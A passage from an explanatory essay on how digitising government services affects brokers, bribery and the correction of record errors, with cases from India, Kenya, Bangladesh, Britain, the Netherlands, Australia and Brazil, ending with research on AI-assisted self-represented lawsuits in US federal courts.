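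In a land dispute, one side's gain is the other's loss, whatever the public budget. If Savita proves her claim to a third of the four acres, her brothers are left with less. A squatter and a speculator in the Amazon compete for land in the same way. Sharp and colleagues' point about agents competing directly therefore applies more to land registries than to most benefits. The advantage of being able to monitor many records at once also matters more there.

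### Where the predictions part

The two sides agree that AI makes it easier to write to the state. They disagree about what happens next, starting with how often the new claims succeed. The optimists are right only if new claimants succeed about as often as people who had lawyers and accountants, or at least often enough to make filing worthwhile. Research cited by Schmitz and colleagues found that cases from people without lawyers have risen sharply in American federal courts since 2022. That rise doesn't show how often these people win, because a person can file a long and fluent claim and still lose.

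Agencies' responses matter as much as the technology, as the invented visit suggests. An agency with too many claims can add a fee, close its website to agents or ask people to come in. It can also hire staff, use AI itself, or grant more from data it already holds, so that fewer people need an agent. Schmitz and colleagues think it plausible that governments will add obstacles because that is quick, while redesigning a service can take years. Optimists have to hope that agencies will choose the slower remedies, or that agents will improve enough to get people past the new obstacles, though no agent can attend an appointment for the labourer.

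People also disagree about who will control the agent. An agent is useful to Savita if it acts for her, tells her what it has filed and leaves the decisions to her. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* distinguishes helpers who explain and prepare an application, preparers who are liable for what they submit, and representatives who act in the applicant's place. An AI system cannot be liable under American law, so Propel thinks agents should start as helpers and never sign anything the user has not seen in full.

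Propel gives a cautionary example from 2015, before chatbots. Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, offered to apply for food stamps on behalf of customers who seemed to qualify. It named itself as their authorised representative and faxed the applications without arranging this with the states. Some arrived as pages of symbols. Intuit soon shut the scheme down, and many families did not know what had happened to their applications.

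## Do brokers disappear when services go online?

Intuit tried to act as a broker for thousands of families at once, but most brokers work on a much smaller scale. A man with a printer near the land office fills in forms for people who can't, or a local politician rings a clerk about a missing file. Putting a service online makes some kinds of help unnecessary and creates demand for others, so whether these brokers disappear, as governments often promise, depends on the help they provide.

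### Influence over officials

In Saharanpur, a city in north India, ration cards give access to subsidised food. Before applications went online, people in the city's Muslim neighbourhoods often got a card through *sifarish*, which means leaning on someone to get something done. A resident asked a local politician, who put pressure on an official and expected votes in return. *'Lean on Me'*, by the anthropologist Chambers, describes what happened when the state moved applications to a website. Chambers interviewed 50 residents and 40 go-betweens in the city in 2016 and 2017.

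When the website was closed to applications, nobody in the office could add a household. Usman, a city councillor, said the voters who blamed him did not understand that "the computer does not listen to any pressure". But Waseem, a local politician for 40 years, said he could still ring officials and get the work done at once whenever the site was open. The software had taken away the officials' control over when people could apply, but they still had some control over what happened next.

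Some residents lost a useful ally. Usman thought that the quotas for subsidised food shortchanged poor areas, and he felt it was his duty to get families registered anyway. Others had never had much help from politicians. Farida, who was divorced, could not get a ration card of her own because her former husband had a connection to a local politician. An elderly woman said that a politician had filled in her pension form before an election and ignored her afterwards.

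### Kiosks, print shops and cybercafés

Chambers found that as the politicians lost influence, private agents moved in. Many of them enrolled people in Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. One agent, Aslam, had spent about 100,000 rupees on equipment and worked in a corner of his father's shop. Enrolment is officially free, but most private outlets charged 100 to 150 rupees. The fee bought help for customers who could not read well or use a computer.

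Competition among agents did not clearly help customers. Naseer, a 21-year-old former agent, said that a company's earnings per card fell from 50 rupees to 15 or 20 once eight to ten companies were working in a city. But applicants could once enrol free at temporary camps, and after the camps closed they had to go to permanent centres, which he said charged from 50 to 1,000 rupees.

The highest fees were for enrolling people without the required documents, not for typing. Naseer's group charged 1,000 rupees for this in Saharanpur and up to 5,000 in Dehradun, a state capital about 60 kilometres away. The process took five minutes. The group offered it only to customers who looked rich, so a poor person with missing papers was the least likely to get it.

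Chambers thinks residents lost some power in the change. Agents can fill in a form but can do little to get an official's mistake corrected, and they want a quick fee, whereas a politician has to face the same voters again.

In Karnataka, the state created new brokers. In 2006 it opened rural kiosks called Nemmadi Kendras, run by a private company, to reduce village accountants' control over land records and other documents. But the accountants and revenue inspectors still had to verify applicants' identities. Raman and Bawa (2012), in *Interacting with the state via ICTs*, report that kiosk operators stayed on good terms with these officials, and that people paid the operators to speed up or skip steps.

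Each application also needed a long list of supporting documents, so many applicants turned to council members, local leaders and activists for help. A villager might now deal with a go-between, a kiosk operator and the accountant instead of the accountant alone. Better-off users found the kiosks convenient. Landless labourers did not benefit, and many had never heard of the kiosks. These findings come from interviews, and there is no count of how many people paid or how much. Raman was also on the team that wrote the harshest study of Bhoomi.

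The pattern also appears outside India. For *Broker bureaucracies* (2025), Hoefsloot, Gupta and colleagues interviewed brokers and observed their work in land administration in Nairobi, Guadalajara and Mumbai. They found typists, consultants, print shops and cybercafés working between citizens and the state, in offices still full of paper. They see these shops as places where the digital state operates, much like its own offices. As long as an agency requires some documents on paper and others in digital form, someone has to convert them, and many applicants own neither a scanner nor a printer.

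### Kenya's land platform

ArdhiSasa, which Kenya launched in April 2021, starting in Nairobi, lets people search land records, transfer titles and renew leases online. Murigi, a journalist, gives an account close to the government's. Mary Njoki, who was buying a plot, confirmed within minutes that the seller owned it and said she had not needed to deal with brokers. A property developer said searches had gone from three days to a few hours, and transfers from months to about 30 days. The lands minister said fraud had fallen significantly.

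But Njoki checked the title because her lawyer had told her to. A Nairobi lawyer told Murigi that every transaction now requires a lawyer, which it did not before. A lawyer who deals with the registry for a fee is also a broker. The platform has probably taken work from informal fixers while guaranteeing work to lawyers.

Buyers may be safer as a result, since a lawyer can lose their licence. Murigi also describes a retired teacher who found a "For Sale" sign on her land in 2019 because somebody had forged her title deed. But a buyer with little money can no longer choose to do without a lawyer.

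Transparency International Kenya (2023), the local branch of the anti-corruption group, studied the same platform through interviews, a survey and group discussions. It credits the digital system with cutting property registration from nine steps and 73 working days to three steps and 12 days. But it also found that professionals waited so long for simple tasks that they went back to the same land officials for help, which gave those officials new opportunities to ask for money. One lawyer's application for a lease approval had been stuck at the first stage for more than a year. In January 2023, lawyers and surveyors marched to the lands ministry to protest.

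Both accounts could be accurate. A straightforward case may take twelve days, and a case that gets stuck still needs somebody who knows an official. Some of the delays may also have eased since 2023.

A lawyer can do little for people whose land rights were never registered. Mwareri (2025) argues in *Gender and the Trajectories of Land Digitalisation in Kenya* that digital land systems favour people with formal claims, who are often men, over women who hold land by custom. She draws on 20 interviews in three counties outside Nairobi.

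### Faster service and bribes in Bangladesh

If people pay brokers and officials mainly to avoid delays, faster service should reduce what they pay. Mattsson (2025), in *Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption*, tested this with applications to update land ownership records, called mutations, in Bangladesh. A junior civil servant runs each sub-district land office and approves or rejects the applications. The law gives the office 45 working days, but in the control group only 56% of applications met that limit.

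An online system already recorded when each application arrived and when the office finished with it. Mattsson used these records to produce a monthly scorecard for each official and sent copies to the official's two supervisors. The scorecard showed how many applications the office had processed on time, how many were overdue and how the office ranked against others, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Mattsson randomly chose which of 311 offices, about 60% of the country's total, received scorecards. The experiment ran for 16 months, until the pandemic ended it in March 2020.

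The share of applications processed on time rose by 6 percentage points, and processing times fell by about 13%. Nearly all the improvement came from offices that had been slower than the median. Their officials had a career incentive to speed up, because slow officials who got scorecards were 17 percentage points less likely to be promoted.

To measure bribes, Mattsson's interviewers waited outside 112 of the offices, spoke to applicants and telephoned them about three months later. On average, the applicants thought somebody like them would normally pay 6,718 taka (about $80), almost six times the official fee of 1,150 taka. This figure was 15% higher in the offices with scorecards. That difference could be due to chance, but the data make it unlikely that scorecards lowered the figure by more than 4%.

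Offices that were already fast did not get any faster with scorecards, but the typical bribe there rose by 38%. Mattsson suggests that officials limit the bribes they take to protect their reputations. A good scorecard improves an official's reputation, so he can ask for more money and accept a little damage to it. This explanation fits the results, but Mattsson developed it after the results had contradicted his original model.

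He also gave some applicants a leaflet saying that offices had become faster, in case they were paying bribes only because they did not know this. The leaflet did not reduce bribes, apparently because applicants were paying for approval as well as speed. On average, they were willing to pay 2,189 taka to have their application processed in seven days, the shortest realistic time, which is much less than the usual bribe.

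The scorecards still left it to the official to approve or refuse a change. Karnataka's newer system changes the record without anyone's approval if nobody objects, so it might reduce bribes even though the scorecards did not. Faster service alone is unlikely to eliminate brokers while officials can still refuse requests.

### Selling places in an online queue

Some brokers exist only because a service is online. In Britain, learner drivers book their practical test through a government website. Resellers use bots, programs that search the site automatically, to take test slots as they appear and then sell them. One reseller can take many slots this way, but could hold only one place in a queue at a counter.

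The resellers profit from a shortage of driving tests. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025), the average wait was 22 weeks in September 2025, up from just over five weeks before the pandemic. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, charges £62 on weekdays, unchanged since 2009, although a test costs it about £86. It has also struggled to recruit examiners. Some learners pay up to £500 for a slot, leaving the reseller as much as £438.

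It is hard to say how many people use resellers. The figure usually quoted, 31%, comes from a public call for evidence in December 2024. The 21,656 people who answered this question included parents and drivers who had already passed, according to the National Audit Office's *Watchdog urges DVSA to address driving test delay backlog*. People angry about resellers were probably more likely to respond, so the share among all learners may be lower.

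A kiosk operator who fills in a form may help someone get a document they would otherwise have gone without, but a test reseller adds no tests, so the buyer gets an earlier date and somebody else waits longer. The auditors also found that the shortage of tests had led some learners to book before they were ready, or at test centres where they did not plan to take the test, so that they could change the booking later. This made the queue even longer.

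DVSA first tried to enforce its terms of use. According to its *Get ready for the changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026), it closed 813 business accounts for misuse in the two years to January 2025 and another 1,044 by March 2026. Meanwhile, traffic on the almost 18-year-old booking site rose fivefold in the year to September 2025, which the auditors blame on bots.

The government then changed the law so that, since 12 May 2026, only learners themselves may book their tests, as DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) explains. A learner can change a booking twice, down from six times, and since June can move it only to one of the three nearest test centres. These limits make a slot harder to resell.

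DVSA's *New driving test booking rules* (2026) reports that the agency has asked Apple and Google to remove booking apps and has suspended 1,178 driving licence numbers from online booking after detecting unusual activity. The affected learners have to telephone instead. Some may have only given their details to an app, so the suspensions partly punish the brokers' customers.

By October 2026 the wait had fallen to just under 20 weeks. Jervis (2026), in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, attributes the drop to the roughly 2.16 million tests examiners carried out over the past year. The number of tests was already rising before the new law, so it is too early to say how much the ban helped. The wait is still about four times as long as before the pandemic, so an earlier slot remains worth paying for.

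Ireland has a similar problem. In August 2026, a minister warned that booking driving tests through third-party apps was creating a backlog (Clarke, 2026, *Minister warns booking driving tests through third-party apps is creating a backlog*).

### What would clients get without a broker?

The best defence of brokers is that many of their clients would otherwise get nothing. *Intermediaries as infrastructure* (2024), based on 18 months of fieldwork around government offices, describes people who simplify procedures for their clients and shield them from officials' indifference. Similarly, in the Pennsylvania trial, more people enrolled for food stamps when a charity offered to help them than when they got only a letter. If 150 rupees gets a family an identity number that it needs for food rations, the fee could be good value.

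A ban on brokers can also remove useful ones. Before May 2026, British driving instructors could book tests for their pupils and swap bookings between learners. Some instructors abused this, but others said they needed the flexibility. DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* reports that opinion in its consultation was split, though most learners wanted full control of their bookings.

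The defence is weaker when somebody else could provide the same help for free. The Pennsylvania charity did not charge applicants, and a state could employ clerks to do what kiosk operators do. Commercial brokers also choose clients who can pay, and they benefit when procedures stay difficult. A kiosk operator in Karnataka would lose customers if the state shortened its list of required documents.

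Nor does the defence cover everything that brokers sell, as a comparison of prices shows.

| Service | Official price | What people paid | What they got for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar enrolment, with the right documents | Free | Usually 100–150 rupees | Equipment and someone to fill in the form |
| Aadhaar enrolment, without them | Not available | 1,000–5,000 rupees | An agent who skipped the checks |
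| Mutation in Bangladesh | 1,150 taka | About 6,700 taka, by applicants' estimates | Approval, and sometimes speed |
| British driving test | £62 | Up to £500 | An earlier date |

The fee for ordinary Aadhaar enrolment is mainly a payment for help, while the other fees are mostly payments for a favourable decision or a place ahead of someone else.

### Did brokers' total income rise or fall?

None of these studies measured the total people paid to everyone involved before and after a service went online. Corruption surveys usually ask about bribes to officials, so a payment that moves from an official to a shop next door looks like a saving.

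Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 applicants each paid an official a 200-rupee bribe before a service went online, or 120,000 rupees in total. Afterwards, only 50 pay a bribe, of 400 rupees each, but 800 pay a kiosk operator 120 rupees each. Bribes fall by 83%, to 20,000 rupees, but kiosk fees add 96,000, so the total applicants pay falls by only 3%, to 116,000. The number of applicants who pay also rises, from 600 to at least 800, and some of the new payers may once have got the document free, as a favour from a councillor.

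A better survey would ask the same households about every payment they made to officials, agents and lawyers, and about their travel costs and lost wages. It would compare places that went online at different times, as Beg did in Punjab. It would also need to include people who gave up, because they pay nothing and would otherwise make a service look cheap.

Mattsson came closest by asking applicants what they had paid to officials and to agents. His results were similar when he left out the agents' fees. But he interviewed people outside land offices, so he missed anyone who never went to one, and his experiment tested scorecards in offices that were already moving online.

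DVSA's records show who booked and changed each driving test slot, but not what the learner paid a reseller. App stores and payment companies hold some of that information. If DVSA could get it, the agency could check whether resellers' income fell after May 2026 or the ban only raised their prices.

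## Who can get a wrong record corrected?

The agents whom Chambers met in Saharanpur could fill in a form, but they could do little about an official's mistake. Mistakes do more damage once agencies share their records, because an error in one office then spreads to others. The person harmed has to find out which office made the entry, persuade officials there to change it, and then visit every other office that acted on the error.

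### One register, many offices

The Netherlands has ten basic registers, including those for people, incomes, vehicles, property and businesses. An office collects a fact once and the rest of government reuses it to pay allowances, levy taxes and look for fraud, so people don't have to give the same details repeatedly. But according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Citizens and businesses not yet at centre of basic registers* (2019), if a detail is wrong, it is very hard for people to trace the error to its source, and nearly impossible to reverse its effects without help from an authority that understands the system.

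The Dutch researchers Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak studied this problem in a 2018 article on the civil registry, which records who lives at which address. In *The Digital Cage*, a talk about their book of the same name, Widlak (2018) describes a woman called Esther who lost almost everything that depended on being a resident, from her parking permit to her right to vote, because she was abroad too often for work.

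Esther's trouble starts with a rule about residence. People who expect to spend more than eight months of a year abroad must leave the register, and a municipality can also remove someone it can't find. The official who removes her decides only whether she lives there. Other agencies then receive her new status, and each applies its own rule. The parking office gives permits only to residents, so it withdraws hers. *Without an address, you do not exist*, a study of homelessness in Belgium, reports in its summary of the 2018 article that losing resident status can end access to every service that requires it.

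None of these offices has looked into where Esther lives. Dutch law generally requires them to use the register's entry, although they are supposed to report an entry they doubt. If she complains to the parking office, its staff can truthfully tell her that they followed the register. The municipality can put her back on the register but cannot undo what the other offices did in the meantime. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Seen from the perspective of citizens, anti-fraud measures and governance* (2014) found that corrections could not always take effect retroactively.

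Esther's entry may not have been wrong, in which case there is no error to correct. If she spent most of the year abroad, the municipality applied its rule correctly, and the harm came from other agencies using that rule to decide questions it was not written for.

In another case, the record was clearly wrong. A Dutch woman, whom Widlak calls Saskia, had her car stolen, and the police registered the theft incorrectly. The state still expected her to have the car inspected. She could not do that without the car, so she was fined and fell into debt. *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence* (Widlak and Peeters, 2020) uses her case to distinguish the burden of getting an error corrected from the burden of its consequences. Even if correcting the police record had taken Saskia only an afternoon, she would still have had to deal with the fines and debt.

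Sharing data between agencies can also make decisions harder to explain. *We are not our data* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, points out that one agency may count only salary as income, while another includes benefits. Officials who receive an income figure from another agency may not know which definition it uses, so they may be unable to tell a citizen why it looks wrong. The group gives no count of such cases.

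In Belgium, some of the people most likely to be missing from the population register are the least able to correct it. Municipalities delete people whose whereabouts they don't know, about 14,000 a year in Brussels, and those people lose the basis for an identity card, health insurance and child allowance. Only 2.8% of the deletions are due to people moving abroad, so *Without an address, you do not exist* infers that many of the others are still in the country. Since 1997 homeless people have been able to use the address of a local welfare centre, but they have to apply themselves and meet the conditions.

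### Finding someone who can change the entry

The Netherlands Court of Audit proposed in 2014 that the government open a central desk with real authority to help people resolve errors in the registers. Five years later there was still no desk, and the auditors warned that people risked being sent from office to office.

A Dutch desk for reporting errors in government records opened in 2021. Panteia's *Evaluatie Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties*, an evaluation for the interior ministry, found that reports to the desk rose from 504 in 2021 to 1,115 in 2023, mostly from citizens. Users generally found the staff expert and helpful. But few people knew about the desk, and its staff had no access to the civil registry and no formal authority to make recommendations to the bodies that keep the records.

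These numbers are very small compared with the likely number of errors. According to Digital Government's *2024 Quality Report on System of Base Registries* (2025), 97.4% of registered addresses match reality. If the other 2.6% is spread evenly over about 18 million residents, roughly 470,000 people have a wrong address on record. Many of these errors are harmless, and municipalities correct many without the desk's involvement. Some people prefer the wrong address, for instance because they get a higher benefit if they appear to live alone.

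Some errors benefit one person and harm another, who may not know about them. Dutch auditors found at least 867 criminal convictions registered under the wrong name, 141 of them for serious violent or sexual offences. Some resulted from typing mistakes and others from identity fraud (Dutch News, *Hundreds of criminal convictions undermined by admin errors*, 2025). The real offender has good reason to keep quiet, and the innocent person may find out only when an employer asks for a criminal record check.

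#### Telangana's land portal

The Indian state of Telangana made land records harder to correct by removing the officials who used to correct them. Its Dharani portal, which opened in October 2020, let a buyer and seller register a sale of farmland and update the land record in one visit. Around the same time, the state abolished its village revenue officers, who had a reputation for taking bribes, and the special courts that heard disputes over land records.

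Owners then found misspelled names, wrong plot sizes, missing plots, and private land on the list of land that nobody may sell. The sub-district officer could complete a sale in minutes but had no general power to correct these mistakes. Owners had to apply through the portal, and most corrections were decided by the district collector, who heads the administration of one of Telangana's 33 districts. Anyone the collector turned down could go to a civil court, which is slow and usually requires a lawyer. The state had taken away village officials' power to change entries, which they could use to fix misspellings as well as to alter records for bribes.

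About 245,000 applications were pending in early 2024, soon after a new government won power on a promise to scrap Dharani. Its replacement, Bhu Bharati, started in April 2025 under a law that lets lower officials make corrections and gives owners a right of appeal within the administration. The state also began posting officials to villages again. Officers who held village meetings that summer received more than 800,000 applications. Some were old requests or claims unrelated to Dharani, but the number suggests that many people with a grievance had never managed to file it through the portal. Receiving applications is easier than settling them, so Bhu Bharati will have to be judged by how many it settles.

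### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, required people to prove their identity with a fingerprint before collecting subsidised food. The check worked only if someone in the household had linked their Aadhaar number to the family's ration card. Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, had kept paying workers without smartcards.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports on a trial in which the state chose at random which of 132 sub-districts would get the fingerprint machines first. Requiring a fingerprint did not reduce leakage, the grain that the state paid for but households never received. Dealers could still give a customer less than the full ration after the fingerprint matched. The average household received about as much food as before, but the slightly less than a quarter of households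 that had no linked number when the trial began received about 10% less.

The state then started using the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should have left, and sent the shop less the next month. Leakage fell, but so did the amount that households received. Some dealers had already sold the missing grain, so they passed the cut on to customers. Over the course of the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. The researchers blame this mainly on how the state managed the change, and a slower transition with exceptions for unlinked families might well have done less harm.

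The fall in leakage is less certain than the losses among unlinked households. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze et al. object that summaries of the study implied that the experiment had shown less leakage after the state introduced fingerprint checks. They are right that the randomised part did not show this. The evidence on the later cuts in supply comes from comparing places and dates, which is reasonable but weaker than randomisation.

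Jharkhand had also been cancelling ration cards that it said belonged to invented households. The same research team found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, The Wire reported. The state could cancel thousands of cards from a list, but each family had to get back on the list individually, and first had to find out why the shop had nothing for it.

### Australia's averaged incomes

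An agency can also reach a wrong decision from a correct record. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported with the annual income on their tax records. If the two did not match, it asked them to explain the difference, sometimes years later. When someone could not, the agency divided their annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

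Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above 100 in that fortnight. Jane is out of work for 13 fortnights and claims the benefit. She then finds a job that pays 2,000 dollars a fortnight and claims nothing for the other 13 fortnights. Her tax record correctly shows 26,000 dollars for the year, an average of 1,000 a fortnight.

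| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | 500 | 50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 6,500 | 650 |
| Debt | 0 | 5,850 |

Jane now has to find old payslips to show that she owes nothing. Previously, staff would normally have asked her employer. The calculation would be right for someone in the same steady job all year, so the scheme fell hardest on people with casual or seasonal work, who were also likely to have the most payslips to find.

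Few people took their debt to a tribunal, but some who did won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided several cases against the agency because an average could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt did not hear about them, and the agency went on averaging. Galanter would expect a repeat player to behave this way, since losing a handful of cases did the agency much less harm than a general rule against averaging would have.

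Legal aid lawyers then took cases to the Federal Court. The agency cancelled the debt of one client, Madeleine Masterton, before a judge could rule on it. In November 2019 it conceded that the debt of another, Deanna Amato, had no legal basis. By the time the court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It agreed to repay what it had collected.

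### Dutch parents and the fraud hunt

Dutch parents can get an allowance for childcare, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. When parliament set up the system in 2005, it decided against a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that the cabinet had in effect argued that the tax authority should work like a machine. Until 2011 the authority's computers could verify claims only after payment, sometimes five years later.

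In 2013 the discovery that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other benefits led to a much tougher policy. Software picked out suspect applications using several dozen indicators, one of which used the applicant's nationality. The data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory. Staff checked the selected applications by hand. The tax authority also stopped payments to every parent at some childcare organisations it suspected of fraud, before looking at the parents individually.

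If the staff found any error, such as an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, they could reduce the allowance to zero. A parent who had received €10,000 and left €100 of her contribution unpaid could therefore have to repay the whole €10,000. If officials thought she had acted with malice or gross negligence, they refused her a personal repayment plan. She then had 24 months to repay and could lose her car or her home. NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022) reports Statistics Netherlands' finding that the main victims were families on low incomes, single parents and people from migrant backgrounds. Dutch News (2021) reported that details of parents labelled as fraudsters also went to other government departments.

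Automation was only part of the cause. The software selected people to check, but staff decided how to treat errors, and ministers wanted them to be strict. The budget added pressure, because the tax authority received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits.

Parents could object, but the tax authority handled objections very slowly, and the highest administrative court backed its all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Most help came from outside the appeal system. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought for families who used one childminding agency, the national ombudsman published a report on 232 of them in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

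#### Who got redress

Parents then had to apply for compensation. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers from the responsible minister. A quick first check had missed 14,805 of these, about a third, who were recognised only after a full assessment. The average payment after a full assessment was about €40,400. The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by then, of which only about €1.7 billion was for these payments.

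Courts ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those dates, nearly four in five. Parents had to go to court to get such an order, so how quickly they got a decision depended partly on having a lawyer or knowing the procedure.

NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims also received compensation, according to seven sources close to the operation and internal documents that the newspaper NRC obtained. That would be almost half of everyone recognised as a victim. It casts doubt on the figure of 14,805 too, since the first check may have been right to turn down some of those parents. The state had strong reasons to give parents the benefit of the doubt after years of treating small errors as fraud, and its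 files were not good enough to tell who was a victim.

### Records with too little in them

Brazil's rural workers can claim a pension earlier than other people, at 55 for women and 60 for men, if they show 15 years of work on the land. Many of them farmed a family plot or cut cane without a contract, so the social security agency's databases contain little about them. They used to support their claims with documents and a statement from a rural workers' union. Since 2019 they have declared their own work history, and the agency checks it against government databases.

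Brazil's pension agency now uses software to decide many claims made through its app. The software can refuse a claim within minutes, and it is more likely to refuse applicants with little on record. Rest of World reported in 2025 that the system rejected a claim from Josélia de Brito, a former sugarcane worker, because its records listed her as a man, a mistake that an official meeting her in person would not have made. Rural workers can appeal, and Brazilian courts grant many pensions that the agency has refused, but a cane cutter who struggles with the app usually needs help from a union or a lawyer to appeal or go to court.

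A missing record is harder to fix than a false one. De Brito could prove her sex with documents she already had, but someone whose employer kept no records has to find witnesses to work done thirty years ago.

### Who appeals and who wins

Agencies rarely publish appeal figures by income or education, so the best evidence is how many people appeal and how many of them win. In the United States, private insurers run a large part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and often require approval before treatment. The health research organisation KFF found that patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and nearly 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

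Out of 100 refusals, then, about 12 led to an appeal and 10 of those succeeded. The other 88 people may have had weaker cases, so we can't assume that 82% of them would have won. But if even a quarter of them had good cases, 22 people went without something they should have had, more than twice as many as won.

Dutch parents appealed far more often. According to figures from the Dutch House of Representatives, about 70,000 had received a full assessment by March 2026 and roughly 29,000 of them were refused. Almost half of those refused, nearly 14,000, objected. By then the scandal was public, at least €30,000 was at stake and parents could get free legal help, which probably explains much of the difference. Only 92 parents had won recognition as victims by objecting, though thousands of objections were still open. A high rate of appeal doesn't mean that many of the original decisions were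 wrong.

Help makes claimants more likely to win. Hazel and Yvette Genn found in *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (1989) that a skilled representative raised a claimant's chance of winning a British social security appeal from 30% to 48%. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that claimants with a representative won American disability hearings at nearly three times the rate of those without one. The American gap probably exaggerates the effect, because representatives there are paid out of successful claims and so prefer strong cases. AI could make an appeal much cheaper to write, but a representative also knows which document is missing and what the tribunal will ask.

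### Were paper records any easier to correct?

Defenders of databases reply that paper records were full of mistakes too, and that nobody knew how many. A dead man's name could stay in a village book for fifty years. A database lets an agency count its errors, publish the total and fix many at once, as the Dutch government tries to do with its yearly quality report. Karnataka learned how many dead people were listed as owners only when it linked its land records to identity numbers.

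Automated systems allow mistakes to be corrected in bulk, which works well when the mistake is a calculation that the system has stored. Robodebt is, surprisingly, the best example. The computers that had claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people also recorded who they were and what each had paid. Once the government accepted that the debts were unlawful, it could refund people without making each one prove a case. The Dutch compensation scheme had to work from poor files and judge what officials had done to each family, so it took years and still seems to have paid many of the wrong people.

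Automation can also prevent errors in some programmes. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance summarised by the Digital Government Hub, found that automation made simple programmes more accurate but could increase errors in complex ones. People with the most complicated circumstances would then face more mistakes and have more trouble correcting them.

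Errors in paper records did less damage in one respect, because they usually stayed in the office that made them, and the owner might hold another document that other offices accepted. A second document helps little where the digital record is the only valid title, or where every office reads the same record. But when someone gets a shared record corrected, the correction applies in every office at once, at least from that day on.

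Most of the errors an agency can count are ones it finds by comparing two lists. Software can find a dead owner, for example, because he appears in both the land record and the register of deaths. But if Mahesh leaves Savita off the family tree, the land record will match the application, and no quality report will include her.

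## Does AI help people win, or only file?

People who cannot get an official to correct a mistake can still complain to a regulator, appeal or sue, and AI has made the paperwork much easier to write. Optimists expect the new claimants to succeed about as often as people who could already afford help. Testing this requires records of both filings and outcomes. The US federal courts and the US agency that takes complaints about banks and lenders publish such records. Neither handles many claims for benefits or land, so their records mostly show what happens when ordinary people use AI against large organisations.

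### More people sue without a lawyer

For about twenty years, roughly 11% of civil cases in the federal courts involved a self-represented litigant, someone without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner cases and found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level, which suggests that most of the additional self-represented litigants would not otherwise have sued. However, some may have otherwise used lawyers, with new clients replacing them in the figures.

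Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only plaintiffs, in about 2.8 million filings, and got almost the same result. The share who represented themselves rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 financial year. Both studies use the same court database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

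Shah and Levy divided case types by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The share of people representing themselves rose sharply in types where that was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely moved in types such as patents and product liability. A chatbot can help write a civil rights complaint, which is largely a well-organised story with the right legal labels, but a patent case needs expert witnesses and months of evidence.

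Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 in immigration cases. These cases are the closest to the benefit and residence decisions that governments automate, since a person refused disability benefits can eventually ask a federal judge to review the refusal. Shah and Levy's conclusion lists immigration and benefit appeals among the categories with the largest increases. This is hard to reconcile with Cohen-Sasson's figures and with Shah and Levy's own grouping, which puts disability reviews among the complex cases. The share could have fallen even if more people filed alone, as long as lawyers' filings grew faster. Disability lawyers look for strong cases, so people with strong cases may have needed a chatbot less.

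Self-represented filings in federal court appear to have risen among poor people, but more among those who were better off. Filing a case costs $405, and plaintiffs who cannot afford it can ask for a waiver. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Cohen-Sasson reports that self-represented filings averaged 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it. If the waiver shares apply to those totals, filings with a waiver rose from about 1,760 to 2,300 a quarter, or 31%, while filings without one rose by 72%.

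### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that it did. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so they could not compare people who had access with people who didn't. They argue instead from the timing, the types of case and the documents. They sampled 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and too few from people without lawyers, so 18% is not an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI.

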